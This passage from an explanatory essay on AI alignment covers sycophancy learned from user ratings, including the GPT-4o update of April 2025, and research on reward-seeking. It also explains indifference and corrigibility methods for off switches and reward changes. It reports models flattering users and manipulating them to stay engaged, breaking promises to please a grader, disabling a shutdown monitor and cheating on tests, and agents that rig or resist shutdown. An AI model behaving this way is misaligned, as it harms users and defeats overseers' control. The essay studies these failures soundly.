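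The main limitation of the work by Williams and colleagues is the lack of real users. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback could teach models to mislead paid human raters about whether answers and code were correct. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to mislead than paid raters, because a model may know a good deal about the user but usually knows nothing about the rater.

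### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model with training that included a reward based on real users' ratings. The rollout finished on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

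OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

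The weighted sum shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.8. If the primary signal has weight $w$ and the ratings have weight $1-w$, the honest reply scores higher when

$$0.8w + 0.6(1-w) > 0.5w + 0.8(1-w),$$

that is, when $w$ is above 0.4. Now suppose $w$ starts at 0.55 and two separate changes to the training each lower it by 0.1. With either change alone, $w$ is 0.45 and honesty still wins. With both, it is 0.35 and the model learns to flatter. Testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

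OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also compared the model with the existing one in a small user trial, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

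The trial with users was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will tend to do well on all of these. It was the testers, judging the replies against their own idea of good behaviour, who noticed that something seemed wrong.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some launches, to invite volunteers to try models early. Its list of process changes doesn't include removing user ratings from the reward. Removing them would lose useful information, since, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually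 means that something went wrong.

How much the ratings contributed to the shift is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see what difference it made. Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of ratings, but only with simulated users.

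### Flattery that people prefer and goodbyes that keep them talking

Other experiments have measured how real people respond to flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two further experiments with 1,604 people, participants read or received advice about conflicts with others, and in one of the experiments the conflict was a real one from their own lives. Sycophantic advice made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

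The same participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who switched from thumbs-up ratings to retention might therefore still reward sycophancy. The evidence on retention is weaker because Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would return but did not observe whether they did.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes that users sent to six popular apps offering a chatbot as a friend or partner. In about four in ten cases, the chatbot replied with an emotional tactic to keep the person there, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

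But the tactics also made people say they were more likely to abandon the app and criticise it to others. Training a companion on the length of each conversation could therefore teach it to drive users away, while a company that trained on retention would have some reason to discourage the more heavy-handed tactics. De Freitas and colleagues did not establish why the chatbots responded this way. Developers may have written the behaviour into the chatbots' instructions, training on engagement may have produced it, or the models may have learned it from human conversations in their training data.

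### Does reinforcement learning teach models to please the grader?

In all these cases, a model learns behaviour that happens to score well. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader (whatever process scores its output) rewards and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning has this effect. The paper calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

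Such a model is hard to detect because it acts like a well-meaning one whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want. Telling a model that the grader rewards something else doesn't work well, since capable models may recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented certain claims as true. One copy of a model might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and a second copy would learn the reverse.

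Let $f$ be one of the two styles, $G$ the grader and $D$ the users or developers who disagree with it. Højmark and colleagues compare how often each copy produces $f$:

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The first term is the rate when the grader wants $f$ and the others don't, and the second is the rate when the preferences are swapped. A positive difference means that the model favors the grader's preference. The test gives the two parties opposing preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

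They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

In another test, which involved honesty, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

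| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. An honest answer from such a model may therefore show only that it expects honesty to score well. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

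This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to its grader, but it doesn't establish how often released chat assistants behave this way. The versions of o3 had no safety training, and the tests involved coding, where models get especially heavy reinforcement learning and can often see clues to how their work will be scored. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested. Their grader was also an automated program whose scoring criteria conflicted with what users or developers wanted. If a user's thumbs-up is the reward, satisfying the grader means giving that user what they will approve of now. The conflict is then between the user's immediate approval and their longer-term interests, which this method has not yet been used to measure.

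### What OpenAI says about engagement and what the states allege

Developers of chat assistants have said that they don't aim to keep people talking. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks and cared more about whether people left having done what they came to do. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It is unclear from the post whether return visits ever influence training, directly or through the choice of which model to release.

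On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated the suits and that large passages are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety when its products were harmful, particularly to children. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

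Arizona goes furthest in its claims about design, alleging that OpenAI built ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged use, including by minors, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. The state also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents or friends. Florida had made a similar case in June, alleging that the chatbot agrees with users in order to prolong conversations, because longer ones yield more data and make people more likely to buy subscriptions, the Miami Herald reported.

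OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for children and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). It added that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity.

The average helps assess whether ChatGPT takes up teenagers' time in general, but it can't rule out dependence in a small group. If 2% of teenage users spent five hours a day on it and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes. Williams and colleagues found that training on ratings can produce harmful behaviour that is similarly concentrated on a few users.

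OpenAI has acknowledged that it trained a version of GPT-4o partly on user ratings, that this version was more sycophantic, and that favourable reactions in a trial helped persuade the company to release it. The allegations that OpenAI rewarded models for time spent or return visits, and that it made ChatGPT agreeable in order to prolong conversations, remain unproven, and no court has ruled on them. Internal records of the reward signals and launch decisions would be much better evidence than the chatbot's manner. *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that state investigators issued a subpoena in June for documents on user engagement and retention.

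## Making an agent indifferent to an event it could influence

The help desk's revised score protected the complaint form because it didn't depend on whether the form was visible. Designers can't leave an event out of the reward when they want it to affect the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent should stop when its principal presses an off switch, and a robot bartender should serve only customers who have passed an age check. But if the reward depends on the switch or the check, the agent may have a reason to interfere with it. Indifference methods adjust the reward so that the agent gains nothing by making the event more or less likely, but still responds to the event if it happens.

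### Armstrong's detonator

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a person with a detonator who is ready to blow it up if it turns against people. If the AI expects to achieve more by surviving, it has a reason to take control of the explosives or the person first.

Promising the AI a fixed reward for its own destruction would not reliably help. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that an agent will give up some reward elsewhere to prevent its shutdown if the reward for shutting down is too low, or to bring it about if that reward is too high. An agent that wanted to be shut down but couldn't reach its own switch might do harm on purpose so that people would press it.

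Armstrong's method instead matches the reward to whatever the agent would otherwise expect. Let $X$ be an event that can turn out as 1 or 0, and let $E$ be a set of possible worlds that share the same history up to that point. $E_1$ and $E_0$ are the worlds in $E$ where $X$ is 1 and 0, and $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ are the agent's average utilities in each. Where $X$ is 0, the agent keeps its original utility $u$. Where $X$ is 1, a world $\omega$ is now worth

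$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 50 if $X$ is 0 and 10 if $X$ is 1. The correction adds 40 to every world where $X$ is 1, so the agent expects 50 either way and won't give up any utility to change the odds of $X$. It still prefers the better worlds among those with the same value of $X$, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change their order. Designers can apply the correction without understanding the utility function $u$, as long as they can alter it.

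Armstrong recommended using something like a quantum measurement for $X$ and connecting the explosives to the result. This would keep the probability constant. It would also prevent the agent from learning in advance that $X$ could not be 0. If the agent did learn this, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. Most events that matter to a principal, including a person pressing a switch, lack these properties.

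### A robot that gives everyone a wristband

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, test several later methods on an imaginary robot that works at the door of a concert and then at the bar. Half the guests are old enough to drink. The robot sees whether a guest looks old enough, and appearances are right two times in three. It can give the guest a wristband, refuse one or check the guest's ID. Checking always gives the right answer but lowers the robot's reward by 1, because it bothers the guest. If the robot decides without checking, there is a 1% chance that a human will check the ID afterwards, correct any mistake and lower the robot's reward by 1. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest who doesn't.

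| What the robot does at the door | Average reward at the door | Average reward at the bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives wristbands to guests who look old enough | −1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 |
| Gives everyone a wristband | −1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 |
| Checks everyone's ID | −1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

If the robot judges guests by appearance, it is wrong about a third of them. A human catches one mistake in a hundred, so fines cost the robot an average of 1/300 per guest. Half the guests get wristbands and buy a drink. If the robot instead gives everyone a wristband, it is wrong about half the guests and fines cost it 1/200 per guest, but every guest can buy a drink unless a human catches the mistake. Making the age check meaningless in this way earns the robot almost twice as much.

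The problem comes from adding the two rewards together. With only the door reward, the robot would judge guests as well as it could, and with only the bar reward, it would serve exactly those who had wristbands. A larger fine could deter the robot, but with these numbers it would have to exceed 249, and the robot would then check the ID of every guest who looked young.

### Riggable and unriggable events

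Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an event $X$ by an indicator, $I_X$, which gives the probability that $X$ happened, judging by everything the agent has seen and done. The event is unriggable if the expected value of the indicator doesn't depend on the agent's policy. That is, for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any history $h$ so far,

$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = I_X^{\pi'}(h).$$

A guest's age is unriggable. The robot can learn it by checking ID, but it can't expect checking to move its estimate in a particular direction. If a guest looks old enough, the robot puts the chance that they are an adult at 2/3. Checking will raise this to 1 with probability 2/3 and lower it to 0 with probability 1/3, so the average is still 2/3. Whether the guest has a wristband is riggable, since the robot hands them out. A user's thumbs-up is also riggable, and so is a principal's permission if the agent can influence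 the decision.

Suppose the agent is to receive reward $R_1$ if $X$ happens and $R_0$ if it doesn't:

$$R = I_X R_1 + (1 - I_X) R_0.$$

If $X$ is unriggable, the agent can't change how much weight each reward gets, so it can only try to do well under both. If $X$ is riggable, it can shift weight towards the reward that gives it a higher score. At the bar, a guest with a wristband is worth 1 to the robot, and a guest without one is worth 0 because the robot doesn't serve that guest. The bar reward therefore equals the share of guests with wristbands, which the robot can raise from a half to nearly one.

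### Who would have had a wristband?

The "policy counterfactual" replaces the riggable event with a question about what would have happened under a default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the policy of always checking ID. Drinks are then profitable if the guest would have had a wristband under that policy, whether or not they have one now. The new event, $Y$, has the indicator

$$I_Y(h) = \sum_s P(s_0 = s \mid h)\, P(X \mid s, \pi_0),$$

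where $s_0$ is the state of the world at the start, $\pi_0$ is the default policy and the sum runs over all possible starting states. The robot works out how likely each starting state is, given what it has seen, and then how likely a wristband would have been from there if it had always checked ID. Its actual policy appears nowhere in the second calculation.

Because the default policy would have given wristbands to all adults and nobody else, $I_Y$ is the probability that the guest is an adult. For a guest who looks too young, this is 1/3, so a drink is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average. Giving that guest a wristband doesn't make the drink worth any more. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot will now give wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

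The robot never has to follow the default policy, but the policy still has to be a sensible standard. If the policy were "give everyone a wristband", a child would have had one 99% of the time, and the robot would earn an average of 0.98 for serving a guest it knew was a child.

The calculation also depends on the robot's model of the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model, and say that if it doesn't, designers must base the calculation on the agent's own estimates. This keeps the agent indifferent, since it acts on those estimates, but the estimates can still be wrong. A robot that wrongly believed nearly all its guests were adults would serve nearly all of them.

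Another drawback is that people lose some control. If a manager took away a guest's wristband because of something the robot had just done, the robot could still be rewarded for serving that guest, because its reward depends on an imagined version of the evening in which it did something else and the guest kept the wristband.

### Rewarding only what a human might have checked

The "causal counterfactual" lets the actual wristband control the robot. It needs a chance event that the robot cannot influence or foresee, such as the human's random ID checks, instead of a default policy. At the bar, the robot now earns 1 for serving a drink to an adult whom the human has checked, loses 1 for serving a child whom the human has checked, and otherwise earns nothing.

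The robot often doesn't know whether a human has checked a guest, but a human check always leaves an adult with a wristband and a child without one. If a human has checked a guest with a wristband, that guest must be an adult, so serving them can only help the robot. For a guest who looks old enough and got a wristband without any fine, the drink is worth 2/299 on average. Serving a guest without a wristband can only hurt, so the robot does best by serving only guests with wristbands.

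At the door, the robot gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands, because the only guests who will matter at the bar are those a human checks, and they will end up with the right wristband whatever the robot does. The robot has only the fines to consider, so it judges guests by their appearance.

If the robot could tell that nobody would check a particular guest, a drink for that guest would be worth 0, and the robot would have no reason to respect the wristband. Even when it can't tell, the bar reward is now so small that another incentive could easily outweigh it.

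Random checks also make possible a method called effective disbelief, in which an agent acts as if some unriggable event $Z$ could never happen. Designers replace the reward $R$ with a constant $c$ whenever $Z$ occurs:

$$R' = c\,I_Z + (1 - I_Z)R.$$

Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to a bet on a coin toss. Someone who receives the same amount on heads no matter how they bet will bet on tails at any odds, just like someone who is sure that heads is impossible.

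For the robot, let $Z$ be "no human checks this guest". The robot then behaves as if a human will check everyone. Going by appearances would bring drinks for half of the guests and fines for a third, an average of 1/6 per guest. Giving everyone a wristband would bring drinks for half and fines for the other half, an average of 0. The robot still knows that humans check only 1% of guests.

### An agent that presses its own switch

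Effective disbelief requires an unriggable event. Soares and colleagues apply a version of Armstrong's correction to a riggable one, the pressing of an off switch. If somebody presses the switch, the correction adjusts the agent's shutdown reward so that its average equals what the agent would have expected had nobody pressed it. They prove that until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the switch, it acts exactly as if it believed nobody would.

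Now suppose the agent will receive a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the off switch if the coin lands tails. The switch would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected reward given that the switch stays unpressed is 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the switch and the correction gives the agent the same 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it then receives 10 however the coin lands, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

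The correction removes any gain from changing how often the switch gets pressed, but the agent can still gain by changing the circumstances in which it gets pressed. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a similar agent, which treats the chance of a press as fixed. With an asteroid approaching Earth, the agent might commit to pressing the switch if the asteroid hit, and then act as if this had made a collision less likely. More realistically, an agent without access to its own switch might commit to doing damage after any bad result, so that people would press the switch.

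Causal reasoning can fix the coin example. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt analyse "causal indifference", which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Let $H$ be the human's instruction, with 1 for "continue" and 0 for "stop", and let $R^N$ and $R^S$ be the normal and shutdown rewards. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

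The "do" means the calculation sets the instruction from outside, whatever the agent has done to influence it. If the calculation sets the switch to "not pressed", the coin still lands tails half the time, so the arm is worth no more than watching. Carey and Everitt point out that this is a kind of path-specific objective, because it leaves out the agent's influence on the instruction.

Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to prepare for both instructions. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend with it, which could respond to a request to stop by opening a new window. A chatbot that plans as if nobody will ever ask it to stop has no reason to avoid setting up a program that keeps opening windows. A causally indifferent chatbot has a reason to avoid this, because half of its calculation concerns the case where the user asks it to stop.

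But neither chatbot has a reason to tell users things that might make them want to stop, because indifference to the instruction removes the motive to inform people as well as the motive to mislead them. The 2026 paper *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also questions whether complete neutrality is desirable. It drops the usual requirement that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, since people might want the agent to encourage such requests if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

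Arbital adds that a causally indifferent agent may misjudge its situation, because it ignores real connections between the switch and the rest of the world. People usually press an off switch because something has gone wrong, and an agent that treats the press as arbitrary may not take this into account. Changing the formula may not solve the problem. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves that no agent can robustly and coherently combine even a weak form of indifference to an event with a condition for choosing sensibly between actions that leave the event equally likely.

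### Paying the agent for a change of reward

Sometimes designers want an agent to pursue one reward, $R$, for a while and then switch to another, $R'$, without preparing for the switch in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is a "corrective reward", which the agent receives once, at the moment of the change:

$$C = V^*(R,h) - V(R',\pi_A,h).$$

The first term is the highest total the agent could expect under the old reward, given the history $h$. The second is the total it expects under the new reward, given its own policy $\pi_A$. The agent therefore receives what it would have earned without the change and gives up in advance what it expects to earn afterward.

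The robot's old reward is the one at the door, and its new reward is the one at the bar. A guest who leaves the door with a wristband and no fine is worth 0 under the old reward and 1 under the new one, so $C$ is −1. Serving that guest earns the robot 1, which brings its total to 0. Across all guests, its average total is −1/300 if it judges guests by appearance and −1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it judges by appearance. It still serves guests with wristbands, because by then the correction is in the past and serving earns more than not serving.

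The correction must match what the agent actually expects. If designers believed that a guest with a wristband was worth only 0.8 at the bar and deducted that amount, each wristband would still gain the agent 0.2. The agent would then earn about 0.10 per guest by going by appearances and about 0.19 by giving everyone a wristband, so the original problem would return.

Corrective rewards can also help train agents that people sometimes interrupt. Sarsa, a standard learning method, estimates a state's value partly from the action that actually comes next. If a human overrides that action, the agent may learn that the state is bad and avoid places where people interrupt it. A correction restores the value that the agent's own choice would have had. Q-learning doesn't need this correction because it assumes that the best available action comes next. Arbital warns against relying on this kind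 of interruptibility in more advanced systems. Agents using these methods are easy to interrupt because they don't represent interruptions, but a more capable agent could understand what an off switch does.

Such an agent might also remove the correction. While the robot is at the door, the correction cancels all the reward it expects to earn at the bar. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent could delete $C$ without gaining or losing any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount, $(1-\epsilon)V(R',\pi_A,h)$, so that the agent still expects a small part of its later reward. But this also brings back a small incentive to influence the event. With the robot's numbers, any $\epsilon$ above 1/297 would make it give everyone a wristband again.

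Soares and colleagues found the same weakness in their off switch. If their agent were writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it would not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machines stopped when somebody pressed the switch. Its shutdown reward would be lower if the machines kept running, but the correction would make up the whole loss.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) responded with a safety layer that the agent has an incentive to protect. His proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and he notes that outside forces in hostile universes may be strong enough to break the layer.

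A more recent proposal gives up exact indifference. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lets the agent refuse any change to its goal at no cost, then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, with a small bonus for accepting:

$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q(s,a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[i=1].$$

Here $i$ is 1 if the agent accepts changes and 0 if it refuses them, and $Q(s,a_0)$ is the total reward it would expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and refusing. Suppose walking straight to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down on the way, and making a detour first to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9. Walking straight there and accepting shutdown is now worth $10 + \delta$, more than any other choice. The agent also considers only the reward for its present action, so it has no later reward to protect.

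Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. They disabled the monitor in 73% of cases when the goal was just to pass the tests, and in 1% with the new goal. They tried to cheat about nine times in ten under both goals. Hudson intended this, because the method is meant to make an agent accept correction, not to improve its original goal. The experiment doesn't show whether training would reliably teach models to accept correction.

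Hudson's proofs also don't cover cases where the agent can block a change without losing anything, so developers would have to make sure that interfering always leaves the agent worse off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

### Agents that influence what they learn to want

In the cases so far, the designers wrote the rewards, even if the agent could influence which one applied. Many systems instead learn what to maximise from people while already acting on what they have learned. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea of rigging to this process.

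In their example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent they ask. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. The child does best to ask the mother, even if asking her reduces the reward by 1 whatever the child does afterwards, since 10 − 1 is more than 1. The child then gives up reward for an answer they already know, although this makes them worse off under both rewards.

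Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never gives up reward in this way. But an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, where it normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns one if the other side wins. With or without the swap, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win rather than a black win is a half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

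They therefore define a stricter property. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if facts about the world settle the correct reward and the agent can only discover them. If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know what they think, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals such a fact. If their opinions are independent, each equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable but still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the right career.

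A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions to an agent about a reward written on paper in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward that somebody will put there in an hour, it can write its own. It can't change that reward if the instruction refers instead to what somebody put there an hour ago, or to what would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. In the last case, it could still tamper with the envelope, but it would learn nothing about the counterfactual reward by doing so.

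The experiment used a small grid with the parents, a pile of money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The standard agent learned its reward from the first parent it visited. If it visited neither, it gave the two careers equal weight. The counterfactual agent used the reward it would have learned by going straight to the mother. The table scores both agents by the mother's answer.

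| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Their answers are independent and unknown | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
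| They agree, but the answer is unknown | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. The standard agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but as long as it didn't ask, the money still counted for half its full value, or 5. Asking would have reduced that to zero, so the agent didn't ask, and by its own measure it earned 4.9. A chat assistant that learned its goal from users' answers could have a similar reason not to ask what they wanted, if it expected the answer to make its task harder.

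The experiment is tiny, and the agents received a correct model of the parents. Applying the method elsewhere would require precise definitions of terms like "asking" and "parent", which Armstrong and colleagues leave aside. They also acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can change it while the agent is running. If a designer decides in advance that the mother's answer is final, the agent can't seek an answer it prefers, but the designer can't later decide that the father was right without again giving the agent something to influence.

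## Scoring actions as if the delicate state took its usual course

In Armstrong and colleagues' grid, the counterfactual agent gained nothing by choosing which parent to ask, because its reward depended on what it would have heard on a default route. Farquhar and colleagues extend this idea to any part of the world that designers don't want an agent to use to gain reward, such as a user's political beliefs. Their method, the path-specific objective, scores an action by its effects on the reward, excluding those that pass through that part of the world.

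### What makes a state delicate

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is both "subtle", meaning that designers would struggle to write a reward for it, and "manipulable", meaning that deliberate action can easily do harm. They describe five ways in which a state can be subtle:

- There may be no right ranking of its possible values, or it may be unethical to build one into software. Political views are an example.
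- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not be able to describe it reliably.
- The designers may be able to write the reward but not enforce it. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, an agent that alters the program might also remove the penalty for altering it.
- The law may forbid the reward. An agent that deliberately moved the market price of an asset might be committing market manipulation.
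- The designers may choose not to reward it because of the agent's place in a larger system. For example, a second agent may rely on it as a measure of the first one's performance. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with asking judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

Better ways of describing what people want could help with an unreliable ranking, but they wouldn't make market manipulation legal or settle which party a user should support.

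An agent can gain by influencing the delicate state even when the reward leaves it out. The help desk's ordinary score didn't mention the form, but the assistant still gained by hiding it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide the state at each step $t$ into a robust part, $S_t$, for which designers can write a reward, and a delicate part, $Z_t$. Each part can affect the other at the next step, and both can affect the reward. In a recommender, the cost of bandwidth might belong to $S$ and users' preferences to $Z$. For the method to be safe, $Z$ must also be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

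### How the calculation works

Each time the agent has to act, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a default action, and assume that the agent will afterwards follow the policy it currently expects to follow.
2. Predict how the delicate state would develop if the agent took the default action now.
3. For each action the agent could take, add up the reward it would bring if the delicate state followed that prediction.
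4. Take the action with the highest total.

The help desk's revised score already works this way. The form is the delicate state, and the default action is to do nothing, which leaves the form visible.

In symbols, the objective for an action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon).$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $\bar a$ is the default action and $\pi$ is the policy for later steps. $Z_{\bar a}$ stands for the values the delicate state would take after the default action, and $\epsilon$ for everything the model treats as random, such as which customers have a fault this week. $G'$ is the causal diagram after the designers remove certain arrows. So the right-hand side is the total reward if the agent does $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate state behaves as though the agent had done $\bar a$.

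Strictly speaking, the two sides differ by a constant. The left-hand side is a path-specific effect, a concept Judea Pearl defined in 2001, which measures how much better an action does than the default. At the help desk, fixing faults scores 7, while hiding the form scores 2, the same as the default, so their effects are 5 and 0. Subtracting 2 from every score doesn't change how the actions rank.

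To get $G'$, the designers delete every arrow into the delicate state from the agent's action or from the robust state, starting at the present step. Deleting only the arrows from the action would leave an indirect route through the robust state. For example, the assistant might rearrange the help pages, which are part of the robust state, so that fewer people visit the form and the company's software later removes it as unused. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent can still take the form's visibility into account.

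Once those arrows are gone, no path runs from the action through $Z$ to the reward, so by the graphical test described earlier, the agent has no control incentive over $Z$. Its actions can still affect the delicate state in the real world, but the agent learns to do well in the altered diagram, so that diagram determines its incentives.

### Three ways to predict the delicate state

Suppose a user has a 40% chance of clicking on a football article today, and a World Cup is about to begin. The recommender could fill the user's feed with football. The table shows what different methods might predict about the user's interest a month from now.

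| Method | Value used for $Z$ after $n$ steps | Predicted chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | 50%, with a mixed feed |
| State baseline | $\bar z \sim \hat p(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | 42%, if interests usually grow slowly |
| Fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$ | 40%, as today |
| Ordinary training | $\bar z \sim p_{\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | 70%, with a feed full of football |

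Here $\bar z$ is the value that the calculation uses for the delicate state, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". A policy baseline simulates what would happen under a default policy, $\bar\pi$, that the designers trust. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice, but the designers must be able to simulate the whole system, including the effect of the World Cup. A state baseline needs only a rule, $\hat p$, for how the delicate state tends to change. A fixed state needs only a record of the delicate state's present value, and works best when designers expect that value to change little.

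Ordinary training uses the recommender's own policy, $\pi$, so it credits the recommender with the extra 20 points of interest that its football feed would create. The other three methods use the same prediction whatever the recommender does, so the recommender gains nothing by making the user keener on football.

The prediction must not depend on anything the action can affect, even indirectly. Suppose the developers updated their rule each month using data from people the recommender had already influenced. The recommender's actions could then affect later predictions, and the incentive might return.

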